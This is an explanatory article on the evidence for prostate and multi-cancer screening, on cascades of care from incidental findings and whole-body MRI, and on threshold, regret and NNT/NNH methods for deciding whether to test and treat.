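The American trial, known as PLCO, assigned about 76,000 men to yearly PSA tests or to usual care, and found no reduction in deaths. But PSA testing was already common in the United States, and Shoag, Mittal and Hu later estimated from the trial's questionnaires that about 90% of the control men had a PSA test before or during the trial. Many men in the screening group who had raised results also did not get a prompt biopsy. PLCO therefore compared organised screening with haphazard screening, and provides little evidence about screening compared with none. Control men in the European trial, ERSPC, also had some tests outside the trial, so it probably underestimated both the benefit and the extra diagnoses.

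The British CAP trial tested a much weaker programme. It randomised general practices, with about 415,000 men aged 50 to 69, either to invite the men for a single PSA test or not to. Only about 36% of those invited had the test. After 15 years, 0.69% of the invited group and 0.78% of the control group had died of prostate cancer, a difference of about one death for every 1,100 men invited. The result fits with ERSPC, since one test that most men skipped should achieve less than repeated testing.

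### American advice, and the rise in metastatic cancer

In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel whose advice influences American doctors and insurers, recommended against PSA screening for all men. A 2017 draft encouraged doctors to tell men aged 55 to 69 about the benefits and harms so that they could decide for themselves (Mathur, 2017, *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*). The final version, the USPSTF's *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2018), kept the advice against screening men aged 70 and over. It also advises doctors not to screen men who haven't said they want it.

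Lin (2023) notes in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* that the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) reversed itself on limited new data. The USPSTF began another update with a draft research plan, *Prostate Cancer* (2023), but does not seem to have published a new draft recommendation since.

Patient groups say that the 2012 advice led to avoidable deaths. ZERO Prostate Cancer's *Nothing About Us Without Us* argues that screening fell and that doctors then diagnosed men, disproportionately Black men, too late to treat them effectively. There is some evidence for this. ERSPC found less metastatic disease in its screening group, so cutting back on screening should increase it somewhat. Desai and colleagues found in American registry data that new diagnoses of metastatic prostate cancer rose by 41% between 2010 and 2018 among men aged 45 to 74.

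The timing doesn't fit the 2012 advice very well. The rise began about two years earlier, and screening takes years to prevent a metastasis, so any effect of the advice should have appeared later. Earlier advice against testing the oldest men may have contributed, but it can't easily explain a rise among younger men. Better scans can also reclassify a man's cancer from localised to metastatic when the disease itself hasn't changed. Less screening probably explains part of the increase, though registry data can't show how much.

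Even if less screening explains the entire rise in late diagnoses, that rise is only one of its effects. In the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), there were about two more deaths from prostate cancer and 26 fewer diagnoses over 23 years for every 1,000 men not invited to screening, compared with those who were invited. Some men would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, which is the best argument for letting them choose.

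### What MRI changes

When ERSPC began, a raised PSA usually led straight to a biopsy, in which a doctor took samples from across the prostate without knowing where a tumour might be. Since small harmless cancers are common in older men, the needle often hit one by chance. Doing an MRI scan first lets men with a clear scan avoid a biopsy and shows doctors where to aim the needle in the others.

The Swedish GÖTEBORG-2 trial tested this within a screening programme. Doctors found low-risk cancers in about 6 per 1,000 men when they sampled only areas that looked suspicious on MRI, compared with 12 per 1,000 when they also sampled the rest of the gland in every man with a raised PSA. They found more serious cancers in about 9 per 1,000 men with the first method and 11 per 1,000 with the second. Sampling only suspicious areas halved the diagnoses most likely to be overdiagnoses, but missed or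 delayed the diagnosis of a few cancers that may have mattered.

A programme that started today would probably produce fewer than 12 extra diagnoses per death averted. How many fewer is unknown, because trials of MRI-led screening haven't run long enough to measure its effect on deaths. An extra diagnosis also need not lead to an operation. Doctors now monitor many low-risk cancers, and ProtecT, a British treatment trial, found that immediate surgery or radiotherapy didn't reduce deaths over 15 years.

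### The British decision

The UK NSC had to decide whether these improvements were enough. It commissioned researchers in Sheffield to model the health effects and costs of several programmes (UK NSC, *Prostate cancer screening evidence review 2025 coversheet*, 2025). The options included inviting all men, only Black men, only men with a family history, or only men with certain gene variants. A draft recommendation in November 2025 led to a 12-week consultation, which drew nearly 1,000 responses, almost 900 of them from members of the public (UK NSC, 2026).

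The committee rejected PSA screening of the whole population, which it considered "likely to cause more harm than good", according to STV News' *Prostate cancer screening only for 'few thousand' high-risk men*. Its final advice, published in May 2026, is to offer a PSA test every two years to men aged 45 to 61 who have a BRCA2 gene variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Only a few thousand men meet these criteria, and they have a higher risk of fast-growing tumours. The draft advice had also included men with BRCA1 variants. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men* (2026) reports that the government accepted the final advice on 2 June and expects to start screening in England in 2027.

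Prostate Cancer Research's *Screening Update* strongly disagrees, objecting that the programme leaves out most men at raised risk, including Black men and men with a family history, and ignores advances in diagnosis. The objection about Black men is harder to answer. A group with more deaths from prostate cancer has more to gain from screening, but it may also have more extra diagnoses, and ERSPC recruited too few Black men to show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

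TRANSFORM, a large British trial comparing ways of screening for prostate cancer, should help in judging whether screening does more good than harm. Prostate Cancer UK's *NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening for men with BRCA2 variant* calls the decision a step towards a programme for all men at risk. In August, UK NSC (2026) said its model would stay open and under review, so the committee can revisit its decision as evidence arrives.

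### One blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for a signal that many kinds of cancer share. In the NHS-Galleri trial, more than 142,000 people in England without symptoms gave three blood samples about a year apart. All of them could have the usual cancer screening, and researchers randomly assigned half to have their samples tested with Galleri as well.

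Galleri did not reduce diagnoses of stage III and IV cancers, taken together, across 12 cancer types, which was the trial's main outcome. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a rate ratio of 1.03 after three rounds, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.14. Even the favourable end of that range is a reduction of just 8%.

The results looked better for stage IV cancers alone, which fell by 22% in the second round and 26% in the third, according to GRAIL's figures in CLP Magazine's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses*. One of the investigators, quoted in University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, calls the reduction clinically meaningful because patients do much worse once a cancer reaches stage IV. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, which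 makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards.

But if stage IV diagnoses fell in the later rounds and the combined total didn't, either stage III diagnoses rose or the first round found enough extra advanced cancers to cancel the fall. Some patients may live longer because their cancer was caught at stage III instead of stage IV, while others may only have learned of it sooner. The first blood test could also have found stage IV cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed a year or two later, which would lower the later counts without helping anyone. Comparing deaths in the two groups would separate these possibilities, but that may take a long time. In ERSPC the difference in deaths was still growing after 16 years.

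## Handling an incidental finding before it sets off a cascade of care

Doctors often come across incidental findings, which are abnormalities found by a test done for another reason. For example, a chest scan after a car crash may show a small lump in the lung. Most such lumps are harmless, but if the doctor investigates, the next test may also be unclear and lead to a third.

A cascade of care is a chain of tests and treatments set off by one unnecessary test or unexpected result. Mold and Stein (1986) applied the word "cascade" to this process in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*. The doctor's or the patient's anxiety can keep it going. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, so the chain gets harder to stop as it goes on.

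### From a reassuring scan to a heart transplant

A 52-year-old woman had chest pain after starting an exercise programme. According to HealthDay's *Before Saying Yes To The Medical Test, Know The Risks And Benefits* (2026), her examination suggested a pulled muscle and a low risk of heart disease, but her doctor ordered a heart CT scan to reassure her. Becker, Galla and Nissen (2011) report in *Left main trunk coronary artery dissection* that the scan showed fatty plaques in several places in her coronary arteries. Her doctors then passed a catheter into the arteries to examine them directly, which tore the left main artery. She had emergency bypass surgery, developed heart failure and eventually needed a transplant.

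The best time to stop was before the scan, because the examination had already given the doctor good reason to reassure her. The doctors could also have stopped after the scan, since plaques are common in middle age and don't explain the pain of a pulled muscle. An exercise test could have checked the blood supply to her heart without putting anything into an artery. Once the artery had torn, the doctors had no choice but to operate. Her case shows how a cascade can end, but such tears are rare.

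Sometimes repeating the first test is enough to prevent a cascade. In *When Numbers Lie*, a 2025 case report, an error with a blood sample made a patient's haemoglobin look dangerously low. Doctors gave a transfusion and put a camera into the patient's stomach to look for bleeding, but found none. A second blood test would probably have prevented both procedures.

### Why thorough testing finds something in most people

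Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test to include 95% of healthy people, so the other 5% get an abnormal result even though nothing is wrong with them. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests of this kind, the probability of at least one abnormal result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

With 50 tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 92%. The true figures are somewhat lower because real tests overlap. For example, two measures of liver function tend to rise together. A scan creates a similar problem because the radiologist examines dozens of structures, any of which may contain a cyst, scar or nodule.

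O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, combined 20 systematic reviews covering 627,073 patients. Incidental findings appeared in 45% of chest CT scans, 38% of CT scans of the colon, 34% of heart MRI scans, and 22% of both brain and spine MRI scans. The share that proved malignant depended heavily on the organ:

| Organ | Malignant share of incidental findings | 95% confidence interval |
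|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (salivary gland) | 5% | 2–10% |
| Brain, adrenal gland | Close to 0% | Up to 0.5% |

Most of these figures come from studies whose results varied widely, and only the adrenal estimate met the reviewers' standards for both consistency and amount of data. A malignant finding is not necessarily dangerous, especially in the thyroid.

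In one review, 917 incidental findings on chest CT needed further investigation and 19 were definitely malignant, which is about 48 investigations for each cancer.

Estimates also depend on what researchers count. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* (2018) left out clearly unimportant findings, and its figure for brain MRI was about a tenth of O'Sullivan's. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* gives the 2018 paper's pooled rate for brain and body together as 3.9%, or 12.8% with findings of uncertain seriousness included. More than two thirds of the people in the larger group therefore had these uncertain findings, which are the most likely to start a cascade.

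### What follows a needless test

Cataract surgery is so safe that testing the heart beforehand doesn't improve the outcome, but many American patients still have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) used Medicare claims to follow 110,183 cataract patients aged 66 or over with no known heart disease. Of the 12,408 who had an ECG before surgery, 15.9% went on within 90 days to have at least one heart test, treatment or specialist visit that the ECG could have prompted.

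Some of those patients would have had this care anyway, so the researchers compared them with patients who had no ECG. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the ECG group had about 11 extra events per 100 patients. When they left out heart tests done before the operation, which might have been part of preparing for it, the estimate fell to 5. Most of the extra events were tests. There were also 1.2 extra heart diagnoses per 100 patients, but only 0.3 extra treatments.

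The ECGs cost Medicare about $3.3 million a year, and the care that followed cost up to $35 million. The $35 million may be an overestimate. Patients who had ECGs lived in areas with more cardiologists, which the comparison didn't adjust for, and their total medical bills were $1,707 higher, three times the $565 attributed to the cascade. They may have been people who got more care of every kind. But the extra events peaked within two weeks of the ECG, as one would expect if the ECG had caused many of them.

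In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed American internists to learn what cascades are like for the people in them, which claims data don't reveal. They analysed 376 responses, a response rate of 44.7%. Almost all respondents had seen cascades. At least once a month, about 31% saw a cascade with no important result, and 15% saw one that led to something important and treatable.

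Most of the doctors (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients in the past year. They mentioned psychological harm (68%) and financial burden (58%) far more often than physical harm (16%). These figures reflect doctors' impressions, and the survey counted dissatisfaction with care as harm, so they don't measure the risk to any one patient. Of the doctors who had investigated their most recent incidental finding, 59% said it had seemed important, 44% were following local norms, and 31% worried about being sued.

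Follow-up costs can vary widely between patients. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* (2025), 36 of roughly 230 people scanned needed follow-up, but the researchers could confirm it for only 15, three of whom had surgery. Follow-up cost 44,988 Swiss francs in total, including 35,208 for one patient with a liver lesion. *Evaluating the Total Healthcare Cost of Inappropriately Ordered Thyroid Ultrasounds* (2025) estimates that 546 unjustified scans led to 56 biopsies and 22 thyroid operations. The study took its biopsy and surgery rates from a wider group of patients, so the true numbers could well be lower.

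### Deciding in advance what to ignore

In the survey, 53% of doctors knew of no guideline for their latest incidental finding. With a management rule, doctors know beforehand which findings to leave alone, usually based on size, because small nodules are less likely to be dangerous. They also don't have to justify doing nothing individually.

For lung nodules, many radiologists use the 2017 guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists. A single solid nodule under 6 mm needs no routine follow-up in an adult at low risk of lung cancer. For a nodule of 6 to 8 mm, the guidelines recommend another CT scan after 6 to 12 months. For a larger one, doctors should consider a CT scan at three months, a PET scan or a biopsy. The guidelines don't cover patients who already have cancer or a weakened immune system.

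For a thyroid nodule seen by chance on CT or MRI, the American College of Radiology generally advises an ultrasound only if the nodule measures at least 15 mm, or 10 mm in patients under 35. If there are suspicious signs, such as abnormal lymph nodes, it advises an ultrasound whatever the nodule's size. Many of the tiny tumours that drove up South Korea's thyroid cancer figures would fall below these limits.

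Much of the evidence that such rules reduce follow-up comes from applying them to patients whom doctors have already investigated. In 2019, Grani and colleagues applied several to 502 thyroid nodules that Italian doctors had sent for biopsy. Following the American College of Radiology's ultrasound criteria would have avoided 268 of the biopsies, and about 2% of the nodules left alone would have been cancers. This shows what would happen if every doctor followed the rule. In practice, such rules probably explain part of the fall in South Korean thyroid diagnoses.

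Telling doctors that a finding is common seems less effective. Jarvik and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in 98 American clinics, supplementing spine scan reports with a note on how often people without back pain have the same abnormalities. Patients had about as much spine care over the following year as before, perhaps because the note left the decision to the doctor.

A rule should also keep doctors from forgetting the findings that matter. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (2026) found that 72% of patients with a possible tumour went home directly from the emergency department, most of them without a documented follow-up plan. The paper estimated from guideline thresholds that 15% to 20% of the cases might be overdiagnosis, so many of the other patients may have needed another appointment.

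### Some findings do save lives

Ignoring findings has a cost, and the UK Biobank, a large British research project, measured part of it in 1,000 volunteers. It compared having a radiologist read every scan with having the radiographer who took the scans pass on only those that looked worrying. *A Just Standard*, an article on the ethics of brain imaging research, gives the results:

| Per 1,000 people scanned | Radiologist reads every scan | Radiographer flags scans for review |
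|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious findings | 179 | 18 |
| Serious diagnosis after follow-up | 21 | 5 |
| False alarms | 158 | 13 |

Reading every scan led to 16 more serious diagnoses and 145 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each extra diagnosis. Many people would accept that trade if all 16 patients benefited, but nobody knows how many did. Some of the diseases may have been untreatable or overdiagnosed. The UK Biobank kept the radiographer system, as *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* explains, and volunteers agree to it before their scan.

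In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, a psychiatrist asks why people can't have the scan and then investigate only the worst findings. The essay gives rough estimates for 1,000 healthy people who have a whole-body MRI. Eight benefit, gaining 32 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) in total, where one QALY is a year in full health. Another 300 have mildly worrying findings and lose about 0.015 QALYs each, or 4.5 in total, to anxiety and the side effects of testing.

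On those numbers the scan does more good than harm, leaving aside money and the harm from biopsies and surgery. But the result depends almost entirely on how many people benefit. If one person gained four QALYs, instead of eight people gaining 32 between them, the gain would be smaller than the 4.5 QALYs lost. The essay's author warns that the estimates are rough, and the number who benefit is the hardest to estimate because no trial has measured it.

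### Whole-body MRI for healthy people

Companies now sell these scans directly to the public. Andrew Lacy, co-founder of the American company Prenuvo, says its scans produce nine findings on average and that he can't remember a scan with none, according to mindbodygreen's *What A Baseline Whole-Body Scan Actually Reveals About Your Health*. The article promotes a podcast made in partnership with Prenuvo.

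Independent figures also show that nearly everyone scanned has a finding. Tools for Practice's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening* (2026) summarises two reviews of people without symptoms. In the older review, 94% had at least one finding and 30% needed more tests. In the newer one, 12% needed more tests. Between 1.1% and 1.6% had a confirmed cancer. There are no randomised trials and no data on deaths.

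Three Prenuvo researchers defend the cancer yield of whole-body MRI in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025) by pointing out that mammography finds cancer in only 0.4% to 0.5% of screens and lung CT in about 1%. But a high detection rate doesn't prove benefit, as South Korea's thyroid scans showed. Whole-body MRI most often finds prostate, kidney, lung and thyroid cancers, and overdiagnosis is common in several of them. Randomised trials have compared deaths with and without mammography and lung CT, but none has done so for whole-body MRI.

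The harm from findings may also be smaller than the 94% suggests. *Reply to Letter to the Editor* (Guniganti and Kierans, 2026) puts the share that is significant or needs follow-up at 10% to 25%, and says that explaining the results clearly prevents most distress. Prenuvo (2026) reports that 92.3% of the customers it surveyed had no anxiety from a false alarm, and 92.7% would have the scan again. The respondents had chosen to be scanned and then agreed to take part in the company's own study. Satisfaction is also a poor test of benefit, because overdiagnosed patients can be satisfied too.

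HealthDay interviewed Lori Baute, a 59-year-old from Florida who bought a scan after a friend developed bladder cancer. The scan showed lesions on her pancreas, which a second MRI found were benign cysts. She still plans to have them scanned every year, and considers the cost and anxiety worthwhile because she feels more in control of her health.

Unless a person is at very high risk of cancer, neither the American College of Radiology nor the American Cancer Society recommends whole-body MRI, and HealthDay reports that no other major medical association does either. The Canadian Association of Radiologists advised against screening people without symptoms in 2025, according to Tools for Practice. The advice differs for people with certain inherited conditions. *The Whole-Body MRI Reporting and Data System Guidelines* describes yearly scans as the recommended approach for Li–Fraumeni syndrome,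 which greatly raises the risk of many cancers. It also includes ONCO-RADS, a five-point scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer, which could support rules for ignoring low-scoring findings.

In 2024, Prenuvo began Hercules, a ten-year study of how well its scans predict important diagnoses. The study won't by itself show whether the scans prevent deaths.

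## Deciding whether to test and treat: thresholds and numbers needed to treat and harm

A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing more, order another test, or treat straight away. The best choice depends on how likely the disease is, how much treatment would help a patient who has it, and how much it would harm a patient who doesn't. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer combined these three factors in a formula in 1975, and extended it to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

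### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has it, after subtracting side effects, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Both must be in the same unit, such as quality-adjusted life-years. On average, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when:

pB > (1 − p)H

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

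p > H / (H + B)

If B is 10 and H is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so a B of 100 and an H of 10 give the same threshold. At this threshold, the doctor treats ten people without the disease for every one who has it, and the benefit to that one person balances the harm to the other ten.

Overdiagnosis lowers B, because B is the average benefit of treatment over everyone with the disease. Suppose half the patients with some cancer gain 10 from treatment, and the other half are overdiagnosed and lose 1. B is then 4.5, and the threshold rises from 9% to 18%. For antibiotics given for a cold, B is below zero, so treatment isn't justified even when the diagnosis is certain.

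### When a test is worth doing

Deciding whether to test requires five more quantities. The true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of them the test misses. The true-negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of people without the disease who test negative, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of them who test positive. The harm of the test itself is r, measured in the same unit as B and H.

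If the doctor tests the patient and treats only after a positive result, the average outcome is:

p·TPR·B − (1 − p)·FPR·H − r

Doing nothing scores zero, so testing is better than doing nothing when this sum is positive. Solving for p gives the testing threshold:

p > (FPR·H + r) / (FPR·H + TPR·B)

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already used almost the same calculation in 1884 to value tornado forecasts, according to Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025).

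If the disease is very likely, the doctor may do better to skip the test and treat. This gains p·FNR·B, because it includes the people with the disease whom the test would have missed, and it avoids the harm r. But it loses (1 − p)·TNR·H, because it also includes healthy people whom a negative result would have spared. Treating without testing is therefore better when:

p·FNR·B + r > (1 − p)·TNR·H

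Solving for p gives what Pauker and Kassirer call the test-treatment threshold:

p > (TNR·H − r) / (TNR·H + FNR·B)

Suppose again that B = 10 and H = 1, and that a test has 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a harm r of 0.05. The testing threshold is 0.15 / 9.1, or about 1.6%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85 / 1.9, or about 45%. Testing gives the best average outcome when the probability of disease is between these thresholds. The table shows the total gain or loss for 1,000 patients, in the same unit as B and H.

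| Probability of disease | Treat nobody | Test, then treat positives | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −59 | −890 |
| 5% | 0 | 305 | −450 |
| 20% | 0 | 1,670 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 0 | 5,310 | 5,600 |

A test can only help if its result could change the decision. For a patient with a 60% probability of disease, a negative result would lower the probability to 14%. That is still above the 9% treatment threshold, so the doctor should treat either way.

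Böttcher and Felder show that the range in which testing is worthwhile narrows as the test becomes more harmful or more expensive. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.05, testing would be worthwhile only between about 7% and 21%, and if r were above 0.73, it would never be worthwhile. For a scan, r should include the cascades that chance findings can set off. These are easy to leave out because the scan itself is nearly harmless.

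Another simplification, using the same cut-off for every patient, makes testing look less useful than it is. Many tests give a number, such as a PSA level, and the doctor chooses the cut-off for a positive result. A lower cut-off would miss fewer cases among patients who probably have the disease, and a higher one would avoid false alarms among those who probably don't. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that a formula with a fixed cut-off makes the range of disease probabilities in which testing is worthwhile too narrow, so doctors who followed it would test too little.

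### Why the formula often favours treatment

Most common treatments help patients who have the disease far more than they harm patients who don't, so the probability of disease needed to justify treatment is low. For suspected tuberculosis, researchers in Rwanda estimated that the benefit of treatment was about 36 times the harm, which gives a threshold of 1/37, or 2.7%. Among patients treated at exactly that probability, 36 of every 37 wouldn't have tuberculosis.

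Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017) conclude in *Rational decision making in medicine* that overtreatment is built into this way of deciding. Regulators approve only drugs whose benefits outweigh their harms, and most people see diagnostic tests as harmless, so the thresholds for testing and treating are low. But if the ratio of 36 is right, treating 36 people unnecessarily isn't overtreatment in the sense of doing more expected harm than good. The ratio covers only illness and death. Including drug costs and the risk that a patient's real illness goes untreated in the meantime would raise the threshold.

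The formula supports withholding treatment when the disease is unlikely, the benefit (B) is small or the harm (H) is serious. If B falls from 10 to 1 while H stays at 1, the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. If B stays at 10 and H rises from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 9% to 33%.

Once a biopsy has confirmed a cancer, p is close to 100% and the formula favours treatment whenever B is above zero. Suppose again that patients with a dangerous cancer gain 10 from surgery and overdiagnosed patients lose 1. A doctor who had to choose between operating now and never operating should then operate even if 90% of these cancers were harmless. Monitoring the tumour and operating only if it grows might be better still, but the formula does not include that option.

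### How well clinicians estimate the probability of disease

A low threshold does less damage if doctors know how likely the disease is. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly doctors. It described four patients and asked how likely each was to have a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, followed in brackets by the correct ranges, which an expert panel worked out from published research.

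| Suspected disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate was too high, and much of the error was present before the test. For chest X-rays and urine cultures, the practitioners adjusted their estimates by about the right amount, but their initial estimates were far too high. With other tests, they also misjudged how much the result should change their estimate. A positive exercise stress test should roughly double the odds of heart disease, but their answers implied a 21-fold increase.

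The survey also asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a hypothetical disease. The disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and the test detects every case but gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 without it. The correct answer is therefore about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

Just over half of the respondents were doctors in training, but experienced doctors made similar errors. Many respondents worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker than average, which may have raised their estimates. They also answered without reference material. One participant told the researchers that estimating probabilities isn't how you do medicine, and if many doctors agree, the survey may be a weaker guide to their everyday decisions.

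Morgan and colleagues asked respondents whether they would treat. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat for heart disease, although the true probability was at most 11%. Larson, a critic quoted in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, mistakenly objects that the researchers didn't ask about treatment decisions, which would leave open the possibility that doctors overestimate the probability and then correct for it when they decide what to do.

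Clinicians who overestimate the probability of a disease can still make the right decision. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of clinicians would still give antibiotics for pneumonia, when its true probability was 10% to 19%. If the benefit of antibiotics were ten times their harm, the threshold for treatment would be a probability of 9%, and they would be right to treat.

The urinary infection case is a clearer mistake. The patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and 71% of respondents would have given him antibiotics after a positive culture. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* cites earlier research in which half of primary care clinicians would treat a urinary infection at a probability of 42.3%. The survey respondents' median estimate was 80%, well above that level, but the correct figure was at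 most 8.3%. Overestimating the probability could by itself explain their decision to treat, even if their threshold was reasonable.

### How well they know the benefits and harms

*Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies covering 13,011 clinicians. Most participants gave correct estimates for only 3 of 28 benefit outcomes and 9 of 69 harm outcomes.

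The studies also recorded the direction of the errors for 22 of the benefits and 58 of the harms. Most participants overestimated the benefit for 7 outcomes and underestimated it for 2. Most underestimated the harm for 20 outcomes and overestimated it for 3. Participants therefore tended to err towards optimism, but there was no majority for either error on the remaining 13 benefits and 35 harms.

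Optimism about treatment lowers the threshold for giving it. A doctor who thinks the benefit (B) is 20 when it is 10, and the harm (H) is 0.5 when it is 1, will use a threshold of 2.4% instead of 9%. If the doctor also puts the probability of disease at 5% when it is 1%, the three errors, each of which can seem minor, together lead to a treatment that is more likely to hurt the patient than help.

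### Thresholds based on regret

Even a well-informed doctor may struggle to put numbers on B and H. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a BRCA1 gene variant who is considering having both breasts removed to prevent cancer. The psychological and social harms are hard to measure.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose asking about regret instead. The doctor rates two mistakes from 0 to 100, where 100 is the greatest regret imaginable. One rating, O, is for failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need (regret of omission). The other, C, is for giving a treatment that the patient turned out not to need (regret of commission). The threshold is:

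p > C / (C + O)

A doctor who rates their regret at 60 for failing to treat and 30 for treating unnecessarily has a treatment threshold of 30/90, or 33%. A doctor who would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment has a threshold of zero and should treat everybody.

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with C in place of H and O in place of B. It gives a different threshold only when doctors' ratings of how they feel about each mistake are out of proportion to what patients lose from it.

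In the tuberculosis example, Djulbegovic and colleagues report that taking regret into account raised the treatment threshold from 2.7% to between 20% and 60%, so the regrets were far out of proportion to the estimated harms and benefits. A threshold of 60% implies that treating someone unnecessarily feels 1.5 times as bad as failing to treat someone with tuberculosis. Omission bias, which makes harm from acting seem worse than harm from not acting, may explain part of this. That weighting is hard to justify as being in the patient's interest unless the original estimate left out some very large harms of treatment.

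Regret can also push doctors towards action. Hemmerich and colleagues found that doctors who had lost a patient during watchful waiting for a small aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, brought forward surgery for later patients, even against guidelines. In another study, patients would accept a possibly mistaken hospice referral only if their chance of dying within six months was above 96%. This may help explain why dying patients typically reach hospice less than a week before death.

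In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether thresholds describe doctors' decisions. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising doctors, written cases of a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lungs. In the basic version, 40 said they would treat. When treatment was more harmful relative to its benefit, only 16 said they would, although the standard formula still favoured treatment. Regret-based thresholds correctly predicted 31 of the 41 decisions in that version. Across all the cases, however, they predicted decisions only slightly better than the standard formula, and the difference could have been due to chance.

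Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that anticipating regret can be rational because it makes people think through the consequences of a mistake. That is a good reason to ask patients what they would regret, but a weaker reason to rely on the doctor's regret, which may include fear of a lawsuit or of looking careless, neither of which is a harm to the patient.

### Numbers needed to treat and harm

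A doctor considering preventive treatment may know that a patient has high blood pressure, but not whether she will have a heart attack without a drug. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out that the original threshold model often doesn't apply when the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Using the model would then count that outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment.

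A simpler way to make these decisions is to compare how many people a treatment helps with how many it harms. The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must have the treatment for one to benefit, and equals 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must have it for one to be harmed, and equals 1 divided by the absolute increase in the risk of that harm. The lower the NNT and the higher the NNH, the better.

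The NNT depends heavily on baseline risk, the patient's risk without treatment. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. Its NNH is then 100.

| Baseline risk | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 | NNT | People harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| 4% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 5 | 200 | 10 |

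If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug does more harm than good below a baseline risk of 4%. Lowering the cut-off for a disease brings in people at lower risk, so the NNT rises while the NNH may not change.

The break-even point also depends on how bad the side effect is. If k is the relative risk reduction, h the added risk of the side effect, and w how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack, treatment is worthwhile when:

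baseline risk > w·h / k

With w = 1, this gives 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%. If a heart attack is five times as bad as the side effect, w is 0.2 and the break-even point falls to 0.8%. The calculation assumes that k and h are the same for everybody, but frail patients may have a higher risk of both heart attacks and side effects.

### What an NNT leaves out

An NNT means little without a time period. In the European prostate screening trial, for example, the number of men invited to prevent one death fell by more than a quarter between 16 and 23 years of follow-up. Harm often comes sooner than benefit, as when surgery causes complications at once but prevents deaths a decade later. A patient unlikely to live another ten years may face the full risk for almost none of the benefit, even if the NNT is low.

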